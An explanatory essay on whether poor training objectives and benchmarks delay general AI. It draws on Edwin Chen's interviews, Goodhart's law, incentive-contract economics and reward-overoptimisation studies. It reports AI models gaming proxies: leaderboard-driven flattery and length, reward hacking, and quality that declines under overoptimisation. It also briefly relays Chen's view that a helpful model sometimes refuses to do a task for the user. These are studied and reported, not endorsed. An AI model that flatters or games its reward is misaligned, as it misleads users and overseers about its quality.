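# Can the wrong objective functions and benchmarks slow progress toward general AI?

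## The claim that AI labs pursue the wrong objective

AI developers train a model by adjusting it to raise or lower some measurable quantity, and they evaluate it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Both measures are proxies for roughly how able and useful the model is, which is harder to measure. Critics argue that the labs have chosen poor proxies, and some argue that this choice is delaying artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

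Lenny's Podcast made a short version of that stronger argument in an interview of 7 December 2025, *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*. Lenny Rachitsky, the host, interviewed Edwin Chen, founder and chief executive of Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI labs. After Chen listed what the labs get wrong, Rachitsky summed up, "AGI is being slowed down by these, basically the wrong objective function". He added that labs pay attention to the wrong benchmarks, and Chen answered, "Yep."

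Rachitsky introduced the word "slowed" just after Chen said that bad incentives push AGI in the wrong direction. The episode's official page, *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*, also describes the topic in terms of direction. Chen's one-word agreement conflates this complaint with a separate one about speed.

Chen gave three kinds of reasons and put the most emphasis on LMArena, a public ranking of models in which visitors compare two answers and vote for the better one. He said voters skim for about two seconds and pick whatever looks flashiest, so the easiest way for a model to climb is to use more bold type, more emojis and much longer answers, even if the content is false. Surge AI checked 500 of the votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Chen said labs can't ignore the ranking because corporate customers ask about it and researchers tell Surge that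 their promotions depend on it.

Chen also worries about engagement, meaning the time people spend with a product. He worked at Google, Facebook and Twitter before founding Surge, and he said that whenever social media companies optimised for engagement, clickbait filled the feeds. He sees flattery in chatbots as the same problem recurring.

Chen's last complaint is about benchmarks themselves. He has said for years that many have wrong answers in the key. In a December 2022 company blog post listed on Plushcap, he reported errors in 36% of HellaSwag, then a popular test for language models. He argued that even sound benchmarks tend to have clear, checkable answers, which makes them easier to improve on than messy work. In his view, this is why models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still had trouble reading PDF files. He said labs also adjust a model's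 instructions, or the number of attempts it gets, to raise its score.

Surge sells much of what this argument recommends, including human demonstrations, human judgments of model answers, scoring guides and simulated workplaces for training. Its revenue passed $1 billion in a year, and SiliconANGLE (2025) named OpenAI and Google among its reported customers. On its product page, Surge AI tells buyers that "Academic benchmarks are easily gamed" and calls human evaluation the gold standard. It has launched an expert-judged leaderboard to rival LMArena. It also publishes benchmarks, including *DAYJOB* (Surge AI, 2026), which tests AI agents in 50 simulated tax jobs. If labs come to distrust user votes and academic tests, they have more reason to buy from Surge.

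That doesn't make Chen wrong, and the same contracts give him an unusually close view of the labs. But his reports of what unnamed researchers say come from an interested party. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* describes another critic with a similar interest, Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI arguing that language models generalise poorly because they lack data, and who is starting a business to supply it.

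People outside the data trade make related criticisms. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who wrote a recent book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, also argue in some form that AI labs pursue the wrong objective.

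### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The labs then put it through several further steps, together called post-training. Chen described these on Lenny's Podcast roughly in the order in which labs took them up:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy demonstrations written by people. Chen compares it to mimicking a master.
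- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of several answers they prefer, and training pushes the model toward answers of the preferred kind.
- Rubrics and verifiers grade an answer in more detail. A rubric is a scorecard; a verifier is a check on whether the answer meets some condition.
- In a reinforcement learning environment, the model works inside a simulation. One of Chen's examples is a financial analyst's spreadsheet, with tools to call and a reward that depends on whether cell B22 holds the correct profit-and-loss figure.

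Reinforcement learning means letting a model try things and adjusting it toward whatever earned more reward. Labs now use newer methods alongside the older ones, so a single model may be trained with all of them.

A badly chosen objective could do more harm as more of the gains in AI come from post-training. Pretraining has one standard target, prediction error, while post-training has many, and people at the lab choose them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Earlier gains had come mostly from larger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining.

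In the strict sense, an objective function (or training objective) is the quantity that training adjusts a model to increase or decrease. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write the general problem in a form that simplifies to:

minimise E(θ) + λΩ(θ), by adjusting θ

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. E measures the model's failures, such as prediction errors or missed reward, on the examples or simulations available for training. Ω is an added term that favours simpler or better-behaved solutions, and λ sets its weight.

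Two gaps separate a trained model from what its developer wants. First, the quantity E in this formula is only a proxy for the developer's intention, because nobody can write "be helpful" or "reason well" as a formula. Second, training never fully reaches even the stated goal, because the model has a finite size, the data are a limited sample of the world, and computing power is limited. Maier and colleagues stress that this second gap remains however well the developer specifies the goal.

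Only the gap between E and the intention counts as a wrong objective. When a model wins olympiad medals but mishandles a PDF, the lab may have rewarded the wrong thing or included too few PDFs in the training data. Ho attributes this to a shortage of data, while Chen's example fits either explanation.

### Four places where a number guides a lab

Chen and other critics use "objective function" to mean more than the formula above. Labs use numbers to guide their research in at least four places, and the numbers work differently in each.

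The training objective directly shapes the model's behaviour. If a reward favours long answers, training makes the answers longer, whether or not the lab intended it.

Labs also use evaluation scores to choose among candidate models. Chen gives the example of a developer who evaluates five checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, and releases the one that scores best. This can distort the result even if no test questions enter the training data. When a team repeatedly tests and adjusts against one benchmark, information about the benchmark influences the team's decisions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls adaptive overfitting. Choosing the top scorer from many versions selects partly for ability and partly for a lucky fit to that test.

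Labs also track product metrics, such as daily users or session length. These are business measures, but they affect the model when product managers ask for changes that would improve them.

The last place is the public benchmark or leaderboard, which the lab uses to advertise. Chen said some companies optimise for academic benchmarks they don't much believe in, because their marketing teams have to show progress on the tests every competitor cites. He said others ignore marketing and work on real tasks.

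In the announcement of its rival leaderboard, Surge AI writes that "Every evaluation is a choice of an objective function." That is true only once somebody acts on the evaluation, because a leaderboard changes a model only if a lab alters the data, the reward or the choice of checkpoint to climb it. Critics of LMArena therefore need evidence that the lab responded to it, which critics of a reward don't need. Errors in a benchmark's answer key distort comparisons between models, but a model learns those errors only if the lab trains on the same faulty items.

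### General capability and Goodhart's law

General capability here means how well a model does across many kinds of task, including ones it was not trained for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current systems "jagged" because they excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. The Decoder reports that the Cambridge researcher Adam Hunt thinks the latest models are becoming more specialised, improving at programming and complex mathematics but stagnating or getting worse at language quality and simple logic. He puts his confidence in this at only about 40%. If he is right, an average over mathematics and coding benchmarks could rise while general capability did not improve.

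Goodhart's law is the usual explanation for why benchmark scores stop tracking ability. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that a benchmark is valid only while performance on it correlates with the ability it was built to detect. That correlation weakens when developers train on data containing the test items, report results selectively, or tune a model to its raters' preferences.

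Suppose a model's score is S = C + T, where C is the capability the benchmark was meant to measure and T is everything else that raises the score, such as familiarity with the question format or a style the voters like. When nobody is trying to raise S, T may differ little between models, so ranking them by S gives nearly the same order as ranking them by C. Once labs try to raise S, they do it in whichever way takes less work. If raising T by ten points takes a week of formatting work and raising C by ten points takes half a year of research, much of the next rise in S will come from T.

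Chasing a score can still be useful, because C may rise as well and may account for most of the gain for a long time. Maier and colleagues describe a worse case, which they call a strong Goodhart regime, in which further optimisation of the proxy lowers what the developer cares about. They argue that nobody can tell in advance when this will begin. They want to limit how hard developers optimise because they worry that people will lose control of powerful systems. A critic who thinks AGI is arriving too slowly, however, draws a different lesson from Goodhart's law.

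### Three claims inside one sentence

Rachitsky's summary packs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

**Scores overstate ability.** In the toy formula, this means T has grown. Researchers can test the claim by checking whether results hold up on new problems of the same kind or on real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides independent support, describing an "evaluation gap" in which performance on tests before release often seems to exaggerate practical usefulness. But the claim alone doesn't imply any delay, because a lab that knows its scores are too high can discount them and carry on.

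**Effort is diverted.** People and computing power go into raising T when they could have gone into raising C. Showing this would require evidence from inside the labs about how researchers spent their months, what the experiments cost and which projects lost out. Surge AI says that managers demand a higher LMArena score within a month, so researchers stop making the model smarter and tune its formatting, length and flattery instead. It names two products, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for the leaderboard and OpenAI's ChatGPT, whose excessive flattery it blames largely on OpenAI's pursuit of a top LMArena rank. Surge doesn't say how many hours this work took, but hours alone wouldn't settle the question, because work aimed at one target can also help with another. Chen said in 2026 that when Surge trained a model in a simulated office with no access to coding, the model also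 got much better at coding.

**General capability arrives later than it would have under better objectives.** This slowdown claim is by far the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe how capable today's systems would be if the labs had pursued something else. Proof that scores were overstated and effort was diverted doesn't prove a slowdown. If labs were short of chips rather than researchers' time, a team that spent a spring working on emoji may have delayed progress very little. Leaderboards may also have sped up progress by attracting money and competitors. A field could also lose years without any gaming, if everyone sincerely worked to raise a score that didn't lead to general capability.

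The claim that the wrong objective slows progress also needs a point of comparison. Chen prefers evaluation by experts, who check the equations and run the code before they judge. This is probably a better measure of C than a two-second vote, but it is slower and more expensive, and a lab that waits longer for each result can run fewer experiments. Whether expert evaluation is worth the delay and expense depends on how misleading the quick vote is.

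Indirect evidence can stand in for the missing history. One can compare labs that cared more and less about leaderboards, or look at how the pace of progress changed when developers changed their objectives. Chen made the first kind of comparison on Lenny's Podcast. Asked why Anthropic's Claude models had led for so long in coding and writing, he credited the data and the choice of what to optimise for, and he later praised Anthropic as unusually principled. Anthropic has been a client of Surge since 2022, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*. Even if he is right, a lab that pulls ahead because of better objectives shows that the other labs' objectives were holding them back, but also gives those labs a strong reason to copy it.

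According to the episode description for Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025), one leading lab's models got worse for six to twelve months without anyone knowing. This is the closest Chen comes to a concrete case of lost time. It would be a serious loss for the lab, but outsiders can't check the claim because the description doesn't name the lab. The field would also lose less than the lab if competitors kept making progress.

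### How Chen put it in June 2026

Half a year later, in an interview with Dan Shipper that Every (2026) published on 24 June, Chen still criticised LMArena but talked at more length about engagement and what AI does for its users. He argued that a model optimised for session length will almost never tell a user to stop, because a product manager would then see an important metric fall. He described asking a chatbot what to do in Tokyo and getting a reply that ended by offering "one weird trick" that locals use to stay warm. He wants the objective to be helping people grow, which sometimes means refusing to do a task for them.

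Shipper doubted that this was common. He didn't notice it much with ChatGPT or Claude, and suggested that chatbots respond to what people say they want rather than to what gets their attention, as social media feeds do.

One of Chen's own stories gives Shipper some support. In December, Chen told Rachitsky that he had spent half an hour with Claude on thirty versions of an email that didn't matter. In June, he said that a newer Claude model had told him to stop and send such an email after about three rounds. Within months, at least one lab seems to have improved the behaviour he had complained about.

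He was also more impressed by the labs' achievements. OpenAI had recently announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Chen called it a very advanced result, well beyond the competition problems of a year earlier. He said he believed in scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, and that it seemed AI would soon be able to do almost anything humans can. In December he had thought AGI would require something new and was a decade or decades away. Now he could see AI automating the average engineer's work, or winning a Fields Medal, within five years. He had clearly become more optimistic, although the two forecasts aren't quite comparable, because the December one was based on the long time needed to go from automating 80% of an engineer's job to 99% and beyond.

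This fits poorly with a large slowdown, because the results he admired came from the same industry whose targets he was criticising. He can reply that one would expect fast progress in mathematics, where answers are easier to check than in most fields. He also still blamed "a mismatch in the optimization objectives" for bad writing, such as models that put a metaphor in every sentence. But much of what he said in June was a complaint about how AI treats its users. A chatbot that ends a pointless conversation is better for its user but may be no closer to AGI than one that keeps talking.

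## How a score steers research and how much effort a flawed score wastes

In the usual account, a benchmark begins to steer a lab's research when developers cite it in model announcements. A team then makes a higher score its goal, engineers build training tasks that resemble the test, and managers release whichever version of the model scores best. If sales and promotions depend on the score, everyone involved has a reason to continue. Only the announcements are public, so there is less evidence for the later steps.

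### From the announcement to the training run

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records the benchmarks found in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers, chosen partly by their standing on LMArena, include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and four Chinese companies. Of the 139 releases, 112 cited at least one benchmark, and together they cited 231.

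A few of these tests have become close to standard. AIME 2025, which uses problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, were the next most popular overall. The fifteenth most cited benchmark appeared in only 16% of releases. Most of the benchmarks (63.2%) were mentioned by only one developer each, and 38.5% appeared in just one release.

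A lab that can choose among 231 tests doesn't have to do well on any particular one, which makes it less likely that one bad score steers the whole industry. The lab can also advertise only its good results without changing its research, which would make the published scores flattering but divert no effort. Pressure to raise a particular score is more plausible for the few tests that many rivals cite, because a missing result would look bad. Four of the fifteen most popular tests are pure mathematics tests and three are coding tests, so any such pressure probably pushes research toward mathematics and coding.

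A developer's research priorities can also shape the benchmarks it creates. For example, a company might decide to work on office tasks and then publish a test of them. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had helped to create and then used on its own models, more than half of them from 2025.

The study also looked at whether developers drop a benchmark once someone finds it faulty. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the exam came after that report, and Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism doesn't seem to affect a benchmark's popularity much. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the exam came out only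 in early 2025 and was still spreading, and nobody knows how many developers would have cited it without the report.

A company's announcements show what it advertises but not what it trained its models on. Evidence about the training has to come from people who have worked in or with the labs.

Ilya Sutskever described this step in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He began with the puzzle of why models that do very well on hard evaluations can still introduce a second bug when a user asks them to fix one, then bring back the first when the user points out the second.

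Part of Sutskever's explanation is that people now have to choose what to train on. Labs didn't have to choose data for pretraining because they used everything, but for reinforcement learning they must decide which tasks to build, and the possibilities are endless. Sutskever said he hears that every company has teams that produce new training environments and add them to the mix. He thinks researchers inadvertently design this training around the evaluations, because they want the model to look good on release day. Patel remarked that the human researchers are then the ones doing the real reward hacking, meaning that they get high scores without the behaviour the scores were supposed to encourage.

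Sutskever's argument also depends on models generalising poorly, because training on tasks that resemble a test would do little harm if the skill carried over to everything else. He illustrated this with two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The second practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student but even more extreme, because labs train them on every competition problem in existence and on generated variations.

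The analogy is a little unfair to the specialist. Someone who does very well after 100 hours is probably more talented than someone who put in 10,000, and Sutskever more or less concedes this when he says that the casual student has "it". Practicing less wouldn't give the specialist that talent, and whether the 9,900 hours saved are a gain depends on how the specialist uses them. So the story is better evidence of a problem with learning methods than of labs picking the wrong targets. The problem it suggests is that models learn less from their training than people do. In the interview, Patel drew a related distinction between adding a wider range of training environments and finding a method that lets a model learn in one environment and improve in another. Sutskever also offered what he called a more whimsical explanation, that reinforcement learning itself makes models too single-minded,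 which could be true whichever tasks the labs chose.

After training, the lab may use the score again to pick which checkpoint to release. The score may also affect researchers' careers. Chen said on Lenny's Podcast that some researchers needed to improve their models' LMArena rankings to get promoted, even though they expected this to make the models less accurate and worse at following instructions.

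If Chen's report is right, some researchers are knowingly making their models worse. But the report is hearsay from an interested party, and Chen doesn't say how many researchers told him this or where they work. The researchers could also be wrong about why their colleagues got promoted. Sutskever was also an interested party, since he had left OpenAI the year before and was running a competing lab, and he prefaced the part of his testimony about environment teams with "From what I hear". Both men could be repeating the same industry talk, so their agreement adds less support than two independent accounts would.

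OpenAI's remark that flawed evaluations affect research priorities makes it more credible that scores steer research, but none of these people say how much work is involved. A dated list of one lab's training environments, compared with the dates when benchmarks became popular, would be far better evidence than more interviews.

### Paying for one task when several matter

Economists have studied this kind of incentive for decades. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who can measure only some of a worker's duties. Its main example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking in order to drill whatever is on the exam. The paper also mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina,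 who in 1989 gave her classes answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. A lab that trained a model on leaked benchmark questions would be inflating the model's score in much the same way.

In the formal version, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, written as a list t. This brings the employer a benefit B(t) and costs the worker C(t). The employer sees only noisy signals of the effort and pays a wage that rises with those signals at rates α. The best rates are the ones that maximise the joint gain

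B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

given that the worker will choose whatever t is best for the worker. The last term is the cost of making a cautious person's income depend on luck: r is the worker's dislike of risk and Σ describes the noise in the signals.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that the cost C depends only on total effort, so attention to one task raises the cost of attention to every other task. A bigger reward for one task then draws effort away from the rest. Under this assumption, they show that the best contract can be a flat wage, even when the employer has good objective measures and the worker responds strongly to pay. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that takes time from it.

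For an AI lab, this is an argument against tying promotions to a benchmark when much of the valuable work doesn't show up in it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one worker gets the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another gets the tasks that are hard to measure. A lab could assign only a small team to the leaderboard, which would limit the diverted effort to that team's work. But both groups work on the same model. If the leaderboard team makes the model's answers longer to please voters, everyone gets longer answers.

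The assumption that work on one task makes another harder can also fail. Sometimes it makes the other task easier, and then rewarding the measurable task also helps the unmeasurable one. How often this happens with AI models is an empirical question about transfer between tasks.

Abolishing the bonus may not be enough, either. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, point out that teachers without a bonus still have a reason to teach to the test if good scores make them look talented and lead to a raise later. Researchers are in a similar position. Even if a lab ignored LMArena in its own promotions, other labs could see the leaderboard and hire based on it.

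Kaarbøe and Olsen also find a case for promoting people on a flawed but checkable measure. If managers promote on their overall impression of someone's talent, staff will work to improve that impression, and this effort may be worth even less to the employer than effort spent on the measure. The drawback of promoting on the measure is that the wrong person sometimes gets the job. So a lab might not do better by replacing a leaderboard target with a manager's judgment, even if everything Chen heard is true.

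### Measuring the loss as an angle

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their risk, which is the amount of luck in the measure, and their distortion, which is the mismatch between what the measure rewards and what the employer values. An automatic check of a mathematical answer may involve little luck and still be badly distorted as a measure of general usefulness. Asking a few experts to judge usefulness directly may reduce the distortion, but their opinions may vary a lot.

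Kaarbøe and Olsen follow Baker in treating distortion as an angle. Suppose a lab puts an amount of effort a₁ into transferable skill and a₂ into test-specific tuning. Each unit of effort on transferable skill raises the score by g₁ and what the lab values by f₁. Each unit on test-specific tuning raises them by g₂ and f₂. The lab has a fixed effort budget, a₁² + a₂² = 1. Because the amounts are squared, doubling the work on one thing uses four times as much of the budget, which is a simple way to represent diminishing returns.

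Under that limit, the lab raises its score most by splitting its effort in the same proportions as g. The value it produces, as a share of the most it could have produced with the same effort, is then

cos θ = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (|f| |g|)

where |f| = √(f₁² + f₂²), |g| is the same for the score, and θ is the angle between f and g when one draws them as arrows. If the arrows point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the lab loses nothing by chasing the score. If they are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and the lab gets nothing of value.

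A score that rewards skill and tuning equally has g = (1, 1). Suppose tuning is slightly useful in itself, perhaps because users like tidy answers, and the true value is f = (1, 0.2). The cosine between g and f is 1.2 / (1.414 × 1.020), or about 0.83, so the lab loses 17% of what it could have achieved. If tuning does harm, with a true value of f = (1, −0.5), the cosine falls to about 0.32 and the lab loses 68%.

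A lab that puts as much effort into tuning as into skill loses only 17% because the budget is squared, so each extra unit of effort on one activity uses up more of the budget than the last. If hours added up instead, an equal split would produce 0.6 where the best plan produces 1, a loss of 40%. If tuning were then even slightly better than skill at raising the score, a lab that cared only about the score would do nothing but tune, and would lose 80%. Nobody has measured these weights for a real benchmark, so the percentages are only illustrations, and they change considerably with the assumptions.

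These figures help with the slowdown claim because they show how large the distortion would have to be. A field moving at 83% of its possible speed takes about twelve years to do ten years' work. At 32%, it takes almost thirty-two. But this conversion assumes that the whole field pursues the same score and that researchers' effort is what limits progress. The wide range of benchmarks in the 2025 announcements counts against the first assumption.

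The calculation also holds the total effort fixed, whereas an employer who knows that a measure is distorted can lean on it less. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's model the best bonus rate, leaving aside career effects, is

α = |f| |g| cos θ / (|g|² + rσ²)

where σ² is the noise in the measure. The bonus shrinks as the angle widens, and the worker then does less. If risk is no concern, it follows from the model that the net benefit falls with the square of the cosine, to 69% and 10% of the ideal in the two examples.

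### Why the angle can widen near the ceiling

The weights in g describe how much a little more effort would add to the score now, and they can change as the score rises. When a model answers 40% of the questions correctly, better reasoning will help with many of the questions it gets wrong. At 95%, the remaining failures are more likely to involve ambiguous wording, an unusual answer format or a mistake in the answer key. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 90%, and it can score higher only by reproducing the mistakes. More skill then adds less to the score than it did before, while tuning may add just as much.

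The table shows what happens to the cosine in the two examples if skill loses its effect on the score and nothing else changes.

| Effect of skill and tuning on the score | Tuning slightly useful (1, 0.2) | Tuning harmful (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1): plenty of room | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| (0.2, 1): near the ceiling | 0.38 | −0.26 |
| (0, 1): skill no longer counts | 0.20 | −0.45 |

A negative cosine means that further work on the score makes the model worse.

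The angle between raising a score and improving skill doesn't have to widen. Gains from tuning to a test can run out, since a model needs to learn an answer format only once, and any further rise has to come from skill. Labs also switch to newer tests. Baack and colleagues found that 71.9% of the benchmarks developers cited in 2025 had come out within the previous three years. The worst waste would then be limited to the time between scores nearing a test's maximum and labs dropping the test, which may be short.

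Something similar can happen inside a training run. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that when training optimises a proxy reward, the true reward commonly rises at first and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises their geometric explanation, which pictures the behaviours available to a model as a solid with flat faces. Training moves through the solid in the direction that raises the proxy, and the true reward rises too as long as that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward. Once training reaches a face, it can only slide along it, and a direction along the face that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward. The ceiling on skill in the table is a simple example of such a face.

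Karwowski and colleagues also derived a stopping rule. A developer who knows an upper limit on the angle can use it to stop before the true reward starts to fall, whichever reward within that limit is the true one. The rule is cautious, so the developer will often stop while the true reward is still rising. It also requires an estimate of the angle, and a developer with a good estimate would already know a lot about what was wrong with the proxy.

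### The over-optimisation curves

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from 2022, when the leading labs relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a lab trains a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a lab can take this second stage of training before the real quality of the answers declines.

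Measuring real quality at every stage would have taken many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Finally, they optimised language models of the GPT-3 family against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

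They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, the team measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and wrote d for its square root. These formulas fitted the gold score R:

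best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at 0. α sets how quickly it improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. Differentiating the best-of-n formula shows that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and it returns to 0 at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The proxy score keeps rising well after the gold score has started to fall, so a lab that watched only the proxy would see no reason to stop.

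Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results well for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more data also reduced the damage, though fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were nearly useless. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Explicitly penalizing that distance, a common safeguard, did not improve the gold score at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

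They also asked why quality falls at all, because noise alone wouldn't make it fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, the share of any proxy gain that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

This is less than 1 but never negative. The same reasoning applies to a lab that releases the best of five checkpoints. If half the variation between their scores is luck, the top checkpoint will on average score 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and about half of that lead will be real. The lab will overstate how good its model is, but it has still made the best choice available and wasted no effort.

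Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model would learn to favour length, and optimisation would keep adding length after it stopped helping. One remedy is to collect fresh preferences and train a new reward model during optimisation. They calculate that doing this in k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score in reinforcement learning, but they didn't test it. The equivalent for a benchmark would be to replace it before optimising for it stops bringing real improvement.

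The experiment used a gold model in place of human labels, a limit the paper acknowledges. Human labels can themselves differ from what people want, so real over-optimisation could be worse than the curves suggest. But a lab's staff can read the model's answers and stop optimising when they get worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well too, although a plain quadratic in d did about as well. Correcting for length, which seemed the likely cause, didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Other researchers have combined several reward models, which reduces over-optimisation but doesn't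 eliminate it.

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clear law. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

so once K exceeds about log M, pushing harder gains nothing and risks a decline. They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to prompts from LMArena. For the smallest proxy the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, but log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the fact that gains from data come slowly. Taken literally, the law says that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase,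 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. A lab that wants much more than that will probably have to look for a better kind of feedback.

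## Predicting the next word as the first objective

At every point in a passage, a language model in pretraining gives each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. Training then adjusts the model so that it would have given more probability to the token that came next. For a single token, the quantity that training lowers is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the right token and ln is the natural logarithm. The average of this over the training text is the cross-entropy loss.

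In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the loss on "Canberra", counted as one token, depends on how much the model has learned.

| What the model has learned | Probability of "Canberra" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Some city name comes next, out of 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| It is one of ten Australian cities | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Canberra is the capital | 0.9 | 0.11 |

A model that knows grammar can reach the first row, but it needs to know geography to reach the last. Other texts require other knowledge. Knowing physics, for example, helps a model predict the next line of a worked physics problem. In a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Ilya Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel that names the culprit on its last page. A model that predicts the name well has probably followed the plot.

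Experimental evidence supports this. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The model was never shown the board, but the team could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they edited that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the edited position.

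But a model can also predict well with an inaccurate representation of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on directions from New York taxi rides. Nearly all its turns were legal, yet the street map they reconstructed from it contained streets that couldn't exist. When they treated 1% of the real streets as closed, the model's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 67%.

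The loss is also an average, so it puts little pressure on rare, difficult steps. If one token in 100,000 depends on a hard deduction, and getting it right cuts the loss there by 5, the average falls by only 0.00005. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated how the loss depends on a model's number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

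The 1.69 is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. A larger model or more text of the same kind could therefore lower the loss by at most about 0.25, and that includes gains from better guesses about spelling, style and trivia as well as from better reasoning.

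### Common mistakes lower the loss too

The loss depends on what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Suppose that 60% of the people who write an answer to "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" say yes and 40% say no. Research has found no such link, so no is the right answer. A model that copies the writers' proportions has an average loss of

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67

while a model that puts 95% of its probability on the right answer has

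−0.6 ln 0.05 − 0.4 ln 0.95 = 1.82

Training therefore pushes the model toward the popular mistake. The model may still learn the truth, because medical journals and internet forums give different answers and it has to predict both. Its answer then depends on which kind of text it seems to be continuing.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to measure this. They wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception or superstition, choosing many because GPT-3 failed on similar ones. The best model they tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged care, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J was 17% less truthful than a related model about fifty times smaller, apparently because it was better at imitating what people say.

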